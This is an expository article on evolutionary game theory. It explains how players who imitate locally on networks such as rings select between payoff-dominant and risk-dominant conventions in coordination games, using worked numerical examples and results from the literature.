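# How local interaction lets imitators settle on the payoff-dominant convention when another convention is risk-dominant

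## The game, the update rules and the networks

In a coordination game, each player does best by making the same choice as the people they interact with, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. A convention is a state in which the whole population makes the same choice. A coordination game has more than one convention, and classical game theory does not determine which one a society will end up with, since nobody gains by abandoning any of them alone. Economists and physicists therefore build evolutionary models, in which players repeatedly revise their choices by a simple rule, and study where the population settles.

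Weidenholzer's (2010) survey of these models, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, introduces the subject with the choice of a text editor. The programme that a writer's co-authors use matters far more to the writer than the one most of the world uses. Suppose one programme is excellent when both co-authors have it and useless when only one does. A second programme is mediocre but can open files from other programmes, though imperfectly. Everyone would be better off if everyone used the first, but a writer who has no idea what the next co-author uses is safer with the second.

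Game theorists call the first choice payoff-dominant and the second risk-dominant. In a well-mixed population, where everybody deals with everybody, the standard models select the risk-dominant convention. The outcome can change when people deal with only a few others and copy whoever among them is doing well. How it changes depends on the game, the copying rule and the network.

### The game

Let P stand for the payoff-dominant strategy and R for the risk-dominant one. Each entry below is what a player earns from one meeting.

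| | against P | against R |
|---|---|---|
| a P-player earns | 1 | 0 |
| an R-player earns | t | r |

Both r and t lie between 0 and 1. P is the better reply to P because t is below 1, and R is the better reply to R because r is above 0, so the game has two conventions. *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) uses the same table with different letters.

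Two P-players earn 1 each and two R-players earn r each, so P is payoff-dominant exactly when r < 1. For risk dominance, imagine a partner who tosses a coin. Against that partner P earns (1 + 0)/2 on average and R earns (t + r)/2, so R is the better reply when r + t > 1. More generally, if a share p of a player's partners play P, then P earns p per meeting and R earns tp + r(1 − p). P is better when

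p > r / (1 − t + r).

Risk dominance of R means that this threshold lies above one half.

The running example has r = 0.7 and t = 0.4. Their sum is 1.1, which is above 1, so R is risk-dominant. The margin is narrow, because P becomes the better reply once about 54% of one's partners play it. The P convention has a payoff 43% higher than that of the R convention.

Other authors write the same game with different payoffs. Subtracting P's payoff against R from every entry, then dividing every entry by the new P-against-P payoff, converts any version to the form used here. In one common version, P earns 2 against P and −b against R, while R earns 0 against P and 1 against R. Adding b to each entry and dividing by 2 + b gives t = b/(2 + b) and r = (1 + b)/(2 + b). R is risk-dominant whenever b exceeds 1. The running example, with t = 0.4 and r = 0.7, corresponds to b = 4/3.

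Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, mostly use a version in which P earns 1 against P and S against R, while R earns T against P and 0 against R. The conversion is

r = −S/(1 − S), t = (T − S)/(1 − S),

and the running example sits at S = −7/3, T = −1. Their condition for R to be risk-dominant, T > S + 1, which also appears in *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (2022), is r + t > 1 after conversion. The stag hunt fits the table too. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare gives in lecture slides, two stag hunters earn 3 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the other does. That makes r and t both equal to 2/3, and hunting stag pays only if the partner joins in with probability above two thirds.

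### Three ways to revise a choice

A player who uses best response works out what each strategy would earn against the neighbours' current strategies and picks the one that would earn more. The player must know the payoff table to do this, but does not try to predict what the neighbours will play next.

Under imitate-the-best, a player copies the strategy of whoever earned most among the players in view, themselves included. The rule requires only that earnings be visible. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) notes that Nowak and May studied it by simulation on a two-dimensional grid. Physicists usually call it unconditional imitation.

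Under proportional imitation, sometimes called the replicator rule, the player compares earnings with one neighbour picked at random. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies that neighbour with a probability equal to the difference in earnings divided by the largest difference that the payoffs and the network allow. The player therefore seldom copies a neighbour who earned only slightly more.

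The three rules can give different results for the same player. In the drawing below, F has three partners, A, B and C, each of whom has two other partners. The payoffs come from the running example, summed over three meetings.

```
        P       P
         \     /
          A: P          A earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0
            |
          F: R          F earns 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.8
         /     \
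      B: R     C: R     B earns 1.8, C earns 1.5
      /  \     /  \
     R    P   P    P
```

Under best response, F keeps R, because R earns 1.8 against these three partners and P would earn only 1. Under imitate-the-best, F switches to P, because A earned more than anyone else F can see. Under proportional imitation, F almost always keeps R. F looks at A with probability 1/3 and then copies A with probability 0.2/3, which is A's payoff lead over F divided by the range of possible payoffs from three meetings (0 to 3). The chance of a switch is therefore about 1 in 45.

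After switching to P, F earns 1, which is less than before. A did well because A had two partners who played P, and F copied A's strategy but does not have the same partners. A best responder in F's position would go straight back to R. But F's switch has also raised A's earnings from 2 to 3, so an imitator who looks around again still sees A earning the most and stays with P.

A model must also specify who revises when. If everyone revises at once, players can keep switching conventions forever. This happens when an even number of best responders are arranged in a circle, each plays with the two people beside them, and P and R alternate. Every P-player has two R-playing neighbours and switches to R, every R-player does the reverse, and the pattern repeats. Weidenholzer avoids this by letting each player revise in a given period only with some probability. Raducha and San Miguel pick one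 player at random at each step. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues varied both the timing and the treatment of ties across about 1.12 million simulations of imitate-the-best and found no effect on which convention won, so these details probably matter less in practice than in proofs.

### Who meets whom, and who sees whom

A network records who plays with whom, and a player's degree d is their number of partners. In a complete network of N players, which is the well-mixed case, everybody plays with everybody else, so d = N − 1.

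On a ring, the players stand in a circle and each plays with the k nearest players on either side. The interaction range is k, so each player has d = 2k partners. In a random regular network, every player also has exactly d partners, but they are chosen at random.

The ring and the random regular network are the same at the two extremes of degree. Raducha and San Miguel point out that a random regular network with d = 2 is a chain of players, or sometimes a few separate chains. A single chain closed on itself is a ring with k = 1. With d = N − 1, both networks are the complete network. At degrees in between, they differ in how much neighbourhoods overlap. On a ring with k = 4, two adjacent players have six partners in common. In a random regular network of 1,000 players with the same degree of 8, two players who are partners have on average about 0.05 partners in common. A cluster of P-players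 on a ring can therefore have many of its links inside the cluster, which is much harder in a sparse random network.

The players an imitator observes need not be the ones it plays with. On a ring, the information range m is the number of players on each side whose choices and earnings a player can observe. With k = 1 and m = 2, player 10 plays with players 9 and 11 but also observes players 8 and 12. Researchers would have this kind of view if their co-authors told them about their other co-authors. Weidenholzer assumes that players always see at least their own partners, so m is never below k, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also simulate players who see fewer people than they play with. Unless an information range is given, players here see only their partners.

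### When the units of payoff matter

The conversions above add a constant to every payoff and multiply the result by a positive number. If all players have the same degree d, this doesn't affect whom they imitate or how likely they are to do so. Adding a constant c raises every player's total by c times d, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying scales all payoff differences by the same factor, including the largest possible difference, by which proportional imitators divide, so the factor cancels. With equal degrees, players also make the same choices whether they compare totals or averages per meeting.

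When players have different numbers of partners, adding a constant to every payoff raises the totals of players with more partners by more, which can change whose total is higher. Suppose an imitator sees a P-player with two partners, both playing P, and an R-player with four partners, three playing R and one playing P. In the normalised running example, the P-player has a total of 2 and the R-player has 3 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.5, so the imitator copies R. In the version with payoffs 2, −4/3, 0 and 1, the P-player has 4 and the R-player has 3, so the imitator copies P, even though the two games are equivalent up to scale and an added constant. Best responders choose the same strategy in both versions because they compare two strategies over the same set of partners.

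*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) makes the general point for proportional imitation of total payoffs. Averaging payoffs per meeting removes the problem, but also any advantage a player might get from having many partners. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) compared total and average payoffs on networks with a few very well-connected players, and found that total payoffs shifted the outcome of coordination games towards the more efficient strategy.

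Raducha and San Miguel state that adding to or multiplying the payoffs does not change the game. This is true for the random regular networks on which they ran most of their simulations. They also used Erdős–Rényi networks, in which chance decides each link separately and degrees differ. On these networks, the statement needs qualification when players imitate on the basis of total payoffs.

### Two meanings of "selected"

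When a paper reports that a population selects P or R, it may be answering either of two questions.

Physicists usually study where a population ends up from a random starting state. Raducha and San Miguel give each player P or R with equal probability, let the players revise without error until nothing changes or the population reaches a steady state, and repeat this a hundred or more times. The outcome can depend on the starting mix. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), which studied stag hunts on networks, found that under proportional imitation, changing the initial share of cooperators moved the boundary between games that ended in full cooperation and games that ended in no cooperation.

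Economists more often ask which convention lasts when players occasionally make mistakes. With a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what the rule prescribes. The population then never settles permanently, because enough mistakes at the right moment will move it from any convention to any other. Over a very long run, the share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it started. A long-run equilibrium is a state whose share does not vanish as ε goes to zero. The term comes from Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*; other authors call such states "stochastically stable".

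Three co-authors are enough to show both questions at work. Each writes with the other two, they revise one at a time in random order by best response, and the payoffs are those of the running example. One P-playing partner out of two is 50%, short of the required 54%, so a player chooses P only when both partners play it. The number of P-players then decides what happens:

| P-players | what follows if nobody errs |
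|---|---|
| 3 | nothing changes |
| 2 | with chance 1/3 the R-player revises first and all end at P; with chance 2/3 a P-player revises first and all end at R |
| 1 | all end at R |
| 0 | nothing changes |

If three coin tosses set the starting state, the group starts at all-P with probability 1/8 and with two P-players with probability 3/8. It ends at P with probability 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, and at R with probability 3/4.

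Suppose a revising player errs with probability ε = 0.01. One mistake can be enough to move the group from all-P to R, and the wait is about 150 revisions. Leaving all-R takes two mistakes, the second made before anyone corrects the first, and the wait is about 15,000 revisions. The group spends roughly 96% of its time at all-R. As ε shrinks, that share goes to 100%, so all-R is the only long-run equilibrium, although a quarter of the random starts still lead to P.

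Counting mistakes in this way works for much larger populations, and Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, turned it into a general method. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the population is certain to reach that convention if no one makes a mistake. The convention's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of this basin. Each state outside the convention has a minimum number of mistakes needed to get from there to the convention, and the coradius is the largest of these minimums.

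A state belongs to a convention's basin only if play is certain to reach that convention, so no state can belong to two basins. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman 2003) uses this definition, but the formula in Weidenholzer's survey requires only a positive probability of reaching the convention. Under that formula, the state with two P-players would belong to both basins, although for a group this small both definitions give the same number of mistakes needed to leave each convention.

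Among the three co-authors, R has radius 2 and coradius 1, while P has radius 1 and coradius 2. Under Ellison's test, a convention is the only long-run equilibrium if its radius exceeds its coradius, and R meets this condition. The expected time until the population first reaches the selected convention grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the power of that convention's coradius.

The test can also be inconclusive, as it is when the same three co-authors imitate the best instead. With two P-players in the group, each of them earns 1 and the R-player earns 0.8, so the R-player switches. With one P-player, that player earns nothing and the others earn 1.1 each, so all end at R. Both conventions now have radius 2 and coradius 2, so neither passes. By symmetry, the group spends half of its time at each convention however small ε becomes, and a random start is equally likely to end at either. Changing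 the rule has changed the number of mistakes needed to move between conventions, even though the game and the people stayed the same, but three players are too few to support any general claim about imitation.

Later arguments that count mistakes assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Norman's paper deals with the case in which they are not, for instance because people err less when more is at stake. In that case, a convention that takes fewer mistakes to leave may still be the harder one to leave.

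Ellison's modified coradius accounts for populations that can pause on the way from one convention to another. Ten mistakes that must happen together are far rarer than ten that can happen one at a time, with the population settling in a resting state after each. The modified coradius therefore takes the number of mistakes along a path and subtracts the radius of every resting state along the way. If a path needs ten single mistakes and passes through nine resting states, each with radius 1, it counts as 10 − 9 = 1 mistake. A convention also passes the test if its radius exceeds its modified coradius.

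## Why well-mixed populations select the risk-dominant convention

In a well-mixed population, each player's partners are everyone else, so the threshold at which P becomes the better reply for one player is a tipping point for the whole population. Let x be the share of the population that plays P, and x* the tipping point, r / (1 + r − t), which is about 0.538 in the running example. If half the population plays P, the P-players earn 0.5 per meeting and the R-players earn 0.55. If 60% play P, the P-players earn 0.6 and the R-players 0.52.

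Best responders in such a population all want R when x is below x* and P when x is above it. Proportional imitators move in the same direction, only more slowly. Suppose R currently earns more. A share x of the players who revise are P-players. Each of them looks at one other player, who plays R with probability 1 − x, and copies that player with a probability equal to the payoff difference. P therefore loses players at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference. When P earns more, the same product gives the rate at which it gains them. P earns x per meeting on average and R earns tx + r(1 − x), which gives

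rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[(1 + r − t)x − r],

where one unit of time is long enough for each player to revise once on average. This is the replicator equation, which biologists also use for strategies that spread through reproduction. The term in square brackets is P's payoff lead, which is negative below x* and positive above it.

In the running example, if half the population starts with P, P's share among imitators at first falls at a rate of 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25 percentage points per unit of time. Among best responders it falls forty times as fast, because every P-player who revises switches to R. Both populations end at R. Raducha and San Miguel found that simulations of these two rules on random networks agree with this mean-field prediction, so sparse connections alone do not help P.

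A population that starts with 60% P-players, however, ends at P under either rule. R attracts the larger range of starting points, but the convention a population settles on still depends on where it starts.

### Counting the mistakes

Mailath and colleagues, whose 1993 paper gave long-run equilibria their name, removed this dependence on the start by letting players make occasional mistakes. In their model everybody plays everybody else in each period, and the strategy that earned more on average gains players. With n P-players in a population of N, each P-player meets n − 1 others who play P. Each R-player meets n P-players and N − n − 1 R-players. P therefore earns more when n − 1 > tn + r(N − n − 1), which rearranges to

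n > (r(N − 1) + 1) / (1 + r − t).

With 100 players and the payoffs of the running example, the right-hand side is 54.1, so moving the population from all-R to P takes 55 mistakes. Moving it from all-P to R takes only 46, since that leaves 54 P-players, one too few. R's radius of 55 exceeds its coradius of 46, so all-R is the only long-run equilibrium.

If everyone revises in every period and errs with probability 1%, the gap of nine mistakes makes a period with 46 or more mistakes about 10^18 times as likely as one with 55 or more. But even the more likely event has a probability below 1 in 10^63, which is too rare to expect in any real population. Weidenholzer reports that Mailath and colleagues recognised this difficulty and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. Even if a better layout exists, far too many typists would have to switch at about the same time. In a large well-mixed population,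 the starting point can therefore decide the outcome for any practical length of time, whatever the long-run equilibrium is.

The selection of R also depends on players being equally likely to make mistakes at both conventions. Weidenholzer describes Bergin and Lipman's objection that contented players may make fewer mistakes. Suppose players err with probability ε at all-R but only ε² at all-P, where they earn more. The 46 mistakes needed to leave all-P are then as unlikely as 92 mistakes with probability ε. Leaving all-R takes only 55 such mistakes, so all-P becomes the long-run equilibrium.

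Kim and Wong raised a different objection, which Weidenholzer also covers, by adding a third strategy to the game. This strategy is worse than both P and R whatever the partner does, and it inflicts a loss on anyone who meets it. If the loss is twice as large for R-players as for P-players, and large enough, a single player who picks the strategy by mistake makes P the better reply for everyone else. One mistake is then enough to take the population from all-R to all-P, which reverses the prediction even though nobody would choose the third strategy deliberately.

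### Why imitation alone does not help P

*Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution* (Sandholm 1998) points out that the players in this model, whom economists often describe as best responders, are closer to imitators. An R-player compares R's current average payoff with P's and switches if P's is higher. A best responder would instead work out what they would earn after switching. The two calculations differ slightly because, when there are n P-players, each of them meets n − 1 others, whereas an R-player who switched would meet n.

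For the 100 players above, leaving all-R takes 54 mistakes under best response and 55 under imitation, while leaving all-P takes 46 under both. This difference matters only in small populations. Sandholm proved that all-R is a long-run equilibrium under best response for any population size, but under imitation it may not be when there are few players. The three co-authors, for example, selected R as best responders but divided their time equally between the conventions as imitators.

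In a well-mixed population, imitators make the same choice whether they copy the single highest earner or the strategy with the higher average payoff. All P-players meet the same mix of partners, so they all earn the same amount, and the same goes for all R-players. A population of imitators therefore behaves almost exactly like a population of best responders, and it selects R for the same reason.

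Imitators who compare payoffs can even adopt a strategy that no best responder would use. Alós-Ferrer (2000), in *Learning, Memory, and Inertia*, gives a two-player example. Each player earns 4 when both use the good strategy. If one switches to the bad strategy by mistake, that player's payoff falls to 2, but the other's falls to 1. The second player then copies the first, who is now earning more, and both earn nothing. The P convention has a milder form of the same weakness. When a P-player meets an R-player, the P-player earns 0 and the R-player earns t, so players who switch to R by mistake lower their partners' earnings more than their own.

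### Meeting only a few neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied best responders who meet only a few others. On a ring, they still select R, but they reach it much faster than in a well-mixed population.

Risk dominance explains why. R is the better reply whenever at least half of a player's partners use it. Suppose k adjacent players on a ring with interaction range k switch to R by mistake. The P-player at either edge of this group now has k R-playing partners out of 2k, exactly half, and switches when the chance to revise comes. The next player along is then in the same position. With k = 2 and one player revising at a time, the start of the spread might look like this:

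```
P  P  P  P  R  R  P  P  P  P
P  P  P  R  R  R  P  P  P  P
P  P  P  R  R  R  R  P  P  P
P  P  R  R  R  R  R  P  P  P
```

The first step can fail because each R-player in the top row has only one R-playing partner out of four and would rather go back to P. Two players want to join the group and two want to leave it, so if one randomly chosen player revises at a time, the group has an even chance of surviving. Once it has three members, each has two R-playing partners, so none wants to leave, and R is certain to take over the ring if no one makes another mistake. P cannot spread in this way, because an R-player at the edge of a block of P-players needs 54% of its partners to play P before it will switch, and at most half do.

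Two neighbours who err in the same period can therefore start a change that takes 46 simultaneous mistakes in the well-mixed population. With 100 players who each err 1% of the time, some pair of neighbours errs together about once every hundred periods. In general, the expected wait for R grows like (1/ε)^k, and k does not rise with population size.

Leaving all-R takes far more mistakes. Any surviving run of k + 1 adjacent R-players is enough to restore the convention, so mistakes must break up every such run on the ring. That takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes, rounded down, or 33 in this example. In Weidenholzer's version of the proof, all-R is the only long-run equilibrium whenever N exceeds (k + 1)², which is nine here.

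The two objections to the well-mixed model are also much weaker on a ring. If mistakes at all-P have probability ε², the k mistakes needed to reach R count as 2k, but the number needed to leave R still grows with N, so a large enough ring selects R. Weidenholzer credits this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. A player who picks the harmful third strategy by mistake affects only a few neighbours. They may switch to P for a while, but in a large enough population R spreads back from the rest of the ring.

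On a large ring, R can win even if players never make mistakes. *Interactive contagion* studies best responders who start from a random mix and meet only their nearest neighbours. It establishes that a sufficiently large population of this kind coordinates on R with probability 1, provided each player has some chance of starting with R. For example, if 1,000 players on a ring with k = 1 each start with R with probability 0.1, there are on average about ten pairs of adjacent R-players, and each pair is stable and expands. The same starting mix in a well-mixed population would lead straight to P, since P's 90% share is far above the tipping point.

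Local interaction by itself therefore works against P. A ring can select P only if the players use some rule other than best response.

### Meeting one random partner

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, kept the large mixed population and the imitators but changed how players meet. In each round, the whole population splits into random pairs, and each player earns the payoff from that one meeting. Raducha and San Miguel describe this as a network in which everyone has one partner and the links change every round.

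In the version that is simplest to analyse, which Weidenholzer uses, players copy the highest earner in the whole population. Suppose everyone plays R and two players switch to P by mistake. In a population of 100, the two meet each other with probability 1/99. If they do, they earn 1 each, while everyone else earns r. All players who revise then copy P, and with some probability everyone revises, so two mistakes are enough to move the whole population to P.

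Leaving P takes many more. As long as more than half the population plays P, at least two P-players must end up in the same pair, because there are not enough R-players to go round. That pair earns 1 and everyone copies it. So at least N/2 players must switch to R by mistake, and even then R gains only if every pair happens to be mixed. With 50 players on each side, the probability of this is about 1 in 10^14. P has radius N/2 and coradius 2, which makes all-P the only long-run equilibrium once there are at least six players. (The formal statement of this result in Weidenholzer's survey names the risk-dominant convention by mistake. The proof and the discussion around it establish the payoff-dominant one.)

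In Robson and Vega-Redondo's original model, players copy the strategy with the higher average payoff in the round just played. Two P-players who meet still earn an average of 1, so two mistakes are still enough to reach P. Leaving P becomes somewhat easier. With 100 players and the payoffs of the running example, 38 players who switch to R by mistake can bring P's average payoff below R's if each of them meets a P-player. That is still far more than two mistakes, so the model still selects P.

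The averages in this model nevertheless differ from those of Mailath and colleagues, where each player's payoff already reflects meetings with the entire population. In this model, the average for a rare strategy may come from two people who met once, so it can be the highest by luck. That kind of luck becomes rare in a bigger population with a fixed rate of mistakes. Suppose 10,000 players are at all-R and 1% of them play P by mistake in each round. Nearly all of the roughly 100 P-players then meet R-players, and P's average is close to 0.01, so a player who compares averages sees no reason to switch. A player who copies the single highest earner may still switch to P, because 100 P-players form at least one P–P pair in roughly two rounds out of five.

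Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, likewise found that with randomly chosen opponents the long-run outcome depends on the population's size and on how often players make mistakes. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for a population of fixed size as mistakes become vanishingly rare. It may not hold for a very large population that makes mistakes at a steady rate.

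Alós-Ferrer and colleagues place the two models at opposite ends of a range, from playing everyone in each period to playing one random partner, and simulate the cases in between.

### Remembering better times

Imitators who meet everybody in every round can also learn what payoff P can give by remembering earlier rounds. In the models so far, players compare only the payoffs of the latest round. If 46 players switch away from P by mistake when everyone is playing it, nobody earns 1 any more, and the players don't remember that they all earned it one round earlier. In *Learning, bounded memory, and inertia*, Alós-Ferrer (2008) lets players copy the most successful action they remember. P is then selected if memory is long enough and everyone revises in every round.

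In the running example, all-P becomes the long-run equilibrium if the 100 players remember just one earlier round. If 46 of them switch to R by mistake, everyone still remembers earning 1 with P and goes back to it. To end the convention, another 46 players must err in the following round, so that the last all-P round drops out of memory, for a total of 92 mistakes. Memory also makes all-R harder to leave, because P must now earn more than the remembered payoff of 0.7 from when everyone played R. This takes 71 P-players instead of 55, which is still fewer than the 92 mistakes needed to leave all-P.

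Players need a longer memory for P to win when P is riskier. Alós-Ferrer's working paper includes a game equivalent to r = 0.4 and t = 0.8, in which P is the better choice only if at least two thirds of one's partners play it. The memory required does not grow with the population. Six players must remember five earlier rounds for P to win, twelve must remember three, and eighteen or more need to remember only two, at least at sizes for which the tipping point is a whole number.

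The result disappears if each player has some fixed chance of not revising in a given round, which economists call inertia. After 46 mistakes, it is then possible that nobody revises until everyone has forgotten the all-P round. No further mistakes are necessary, so R is selected again however long the memory. Alós-Ferrer concludes that the usual way of modelling inertia assumes away memory. There is also reason to doubt that the selection of R under inertia tells us much about actual behaviour. A freeze of the entire population adds nothing to the count of mistakes, because its probability does not depend on ε, but in a large population it may be extremely unlikely.

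These models differ in whether an imitator can see the payoff that P-players get from one another. If payoffs are averaged over meetings with the whole population, imitators can't see it while P-players are few. Under random pairing, a single chance meeting between two P-players can reveal it, and memory can preserve it after the convention has been disturbed. On a fixed network, a cluster of P-players who mostly meet each other might keep it visible every round, provided that neighboring R-players can see someone far enough inside the cluster.

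## A ring where each player meets only two neighbours

On a ring with k = 1, each player plays with the person on either side and sees nobody else. Suppose two players on an all-R ring switch to P by mistake and happen to be neighbours. With the payoffs of the running example (r = 0.7, t = 0.4), summed over two meetings, the players around them earn:

```
plays    R     R     P     P     R     R
earns   1.4   1.1   1.0   1.0   1.1   1.4
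```

Each P-player earns 1 from the other and nothing from the R-player on the far side. That R-player earns 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so both P-players go back to R. Three P-players do better:

```
plays    R     R     P     P     P     R     R
earns   1.4   1.1   1.0   2.0   1.0   1.1   1.4
```

In a block of three P-players, the middle one earns 2, the most anyone can earn in this game. The P-players on either side see this and keep P. But the block does not grow. The R-player at its edge earns 1.1 and sees a P-player earning 1.0 and another R-player earning 1.4, so it keeps R. It cannot see the player who earns 2, who is two places away. A longer block of P-players has the same edges, so it does not grow either.

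R needs only two adjacent players to survive:

```
plays    P     P     R     R     P     P
earns   2.0   1.0   1.1   1.1   1.0   2.0
```

Each R-player earns more than the neighbouring P-player and keeps playing R. The P-players at the edge also keep playing P, because each can see another P-player earning 2.

Where a long block of P-players meets a long block of R-players, the P-player at the border earns 1 and the R-player at the border earns r + t. Each has one neighbour of each kind, which matches the definition of risk dominance, where a partner chooses between the conventions by coin toss. R is therefore risk-dominant exactly when the R-player at the border earns more than the P-player there, so risk dominance affects whom players imitate even though they never consider risk.

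### A ring divided into blocks

If nobody makes a mistake, any three adjacent P-players keep playing P forever, and any two adjacent R-players keep playing R forever. When coin tosses set the starting choices of 100 players, the ring contains at least one group of each kind in more than 999 starts out of 1,000. It then settles into a mix of P and R blocks. Best responders on the same ring would nearly always end up all playing R from such a start, because their R blocks expand.

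Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that mixed resting states of this kind made no practical difference in their simulations. But they drew the interaction and information ranges at random from all the values that would fit on rings of 20 to 60 players, so very few simulations had players who both met and saw only their two neighbours. On that ring, a population that makes no mistakes almost always ends up in a mixed state.

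### Moving between conventions one mistake at a time

Occasional mistakes can move the borders between blocks. If the P-player at a border switches to R by mistake, the R block grows by one player and is just as stable as before, so the ring stays in its new state until the next mistake.

In a ring of 100 players who all play P, a single player who switches to R by mistake earns only 0.8 and goes back to P, so the first R block needs two adjacent mistakes in the same round. After that, 95 further mistakes, one at a time, can shrink the P block to three players. One more leaves two P-players, who then copy R. The whole path takes 98 mistakes and passes through 96 resting states. Because one mistake is enough to leave each resting state, Ellison's modified coradius subtracts 1 for each, and the path counts as two mistakes.

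The ring can return from all-R to all-P along the same path, one mistake at a time, but this is harder to start because two P-players cannot survive among R-players. Three adjacent players must switch to P by mistake at the same time. All-R therefore has a radius of 3 and a modified coradius of 2, so it is the only long-run equilibrium.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) used this argument in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* to show that R is selected when imitators meet only their two nearest neighbours. *Imitation and Local Interactions* (2021) confirms the result for all games in which R is risk-dominant and t is below r, as part of a more general analysis of rings. P is even easier to leave when t is above one half. A single R-player among P-players then earns 2t, more than the 1 that each neighbour earns, so one mistake is enough to start an R block. In the stag hunt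 with r and t both equal to 2/3, moving from P to R takes one mistake, while moving from R to P still takes three.

Very small groups show the same advantage. When the three co-authors were imitators, they favoured neither convention, but four co-authors in a ring, each writing with two of the others, select R. If two adjacent co-authors play P and the other two play R, the R-players earn 1.1 and the P-players 1, so all end at R. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move the group from all-P to all-R, while leaving all-R takes three.

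R also has an advantage once both strategies have long blocks. Suppose everyone revises in every round and the third P-player from a border switches to R by mistake:

```
plays    P     P     R     P     P     R     R
earns   2.0   1.0   0.8   1.0   1.0   1.1   1.4
```

The player who erred goes back to P, but the last P-player before the border no longer sees anyone earning 2. The highest earner it can see is the neighbouring R-player, with 1.1, so it switches and joins the R block. The corresponding mistake by the third R-player from the border changes nothing, because the last R-player still earns more than the P-player beside it. A mistake by either of the two players nearest the border, on either side, moves the border one place into that side. At each border, three possible single mistakes therefore expand the R block, and only two expand the P block. On a ring of 100 players, a new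 R block often takes over, while a new P block almost never does.

R blocks also start more often. If each player errs 1% of the time, a given pair of neighbours errs together once in 10,000 rounds and a given trio once in a million. A larger ring has more places for either kind of block to start, so the 100 to 1 ratio does not depend on population size.

The process is still much slower than among best responders, for whom a surviving R block spreads without further mistakes. With three mistakes in R's favour for every two in P's, an R block gains on average one player for every five mistakes that move a border. A single block therefore needs roughly 500 such mistakes to take over a ring of 100 players, rather than the 98 on the direct path. The long-run equilibrium is all-R, but if mistakes are rare, a population on this ring could remain divided for a very long time.

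### When the safer convention also pays more

P has difficulty on this ring, but imitators there do not always pick the risk-dominant convention. Chen, Chow and Wu (2012) showed this in *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency*, using Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer's model with one convention that is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. That convention can emerge in the long run, but so can the other one and some mixed states.

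Two examples show how this can happen. In the notation used here, P is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant when r + t is below 1. Let r = 0.6 and t = 0.2, and suppose that in each round only some of the players revise. Two adjacent P-players now survive among R-players, since they earn 1 and the R-players beside them earn 0.8. Two mistakes are therefore enough to leave all-R. But two mistakes can also be enough to leave all-P, if they fall on either side of one player:

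```
plays    P     P     R     P     R     P     P
earns   2.0   1.0   0.4   0.0   0.4   1.0   2.0
```

The P-player in the middle earns nothing and sees two R-players earning 0.4. If this player revises before they do, it copies them, making three adjacent R-players. The middle one earns 1.2, more than the P-players bordering the block, so the block survives. Leaving either convention then takes two mistakes, and both are long-run equilibria, although R has a lower payoff and is riskier.

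In a game with r = 0.2 and t = 0.7, a mixed state can last if isolated R-players are scattered through a population that mostly plays P. A lone R-player among P-players earns 1.4 and has no reason to change. Its neighbours earn only 1, but each can see a P-player earning 2, so they do not copy the R-player. Two adjacent R-players would earn 0.9 each and want to switch.

### Copying the higher average

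The players so far copy the single highest earner in view. Under a different rule, each player compares the average earnings of the P-players and the R-players in view and adopts the strategy with the higher average. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked used this rule in the paper that introduced this style of ring analysis, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1998. Their main subject was altruism, but they also analysed coordination games in an earlier version, *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (1996).

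At a border between two long blocks, the last P-player sees itself earning 1 and another P-player earning 2, an average of 1.5. It switches to R only if the R-player next door earns more than that. The last R-player sees itself earning r + t and another R-player earning 2r. It switches to P if the average of these is below 1. There are three possibilities:

| payoffs | at the border |
|---|---|
| r + t > 3/2 | R advances |
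| 3r + t < 2 | P advances |
| neither | nobody moves |

The running example falls in the last row, because r + t is 1.1 and 3r + t is 2.5. Blocks stay where they are, the small clusters survive or fail as they did before, and R is again the only long-run equilibrium.

P can advance only if R-players earn more from meeting a P-player than from meeting each other. For example, r = 0.4 and t = 0.7 give the same r + t as the running example, but 3r + t is now 1.9. The R-player at a border earns 1.1 and the R-player behind it earns 0.8, an average of 0.95. The P-player next door earns 1, so the R-player at the border switches to P.

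If everyone revises in every round, three adjacent mistakes are therefore enough to spread P around an all-R ring of any size. P stops spreading only when one or two R-players remain. Two adjacent R-players earn 1.1 each, with no lower-earning R-player behind them to reduce the average, and a lone R-player earns 1.4. Further mistakes can create or remove such pockets of R. The pockets cannot easily fill the ring, because those that come too close merge into a longer R block, which then shrinks. On a large ring, the population spends nearly all its time either at all-P or in states where small pockets of R interrupt longer blocks of P.

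Chen, Chow and Wu (2013), in *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, analysed the long run under this rule for players with two neighbours. They found that the payoff-dominant convention can survive and derived the conditions under which players of both strategies coexist. Otherwise, R is the only long-run equilibrium. In the example with r = 0.4, imitators who copy the highest earner select R, and a single mistake is enough to start a lasting R block. If imitators compare averages instead, at least 60% of the population plays P nearly all the time.

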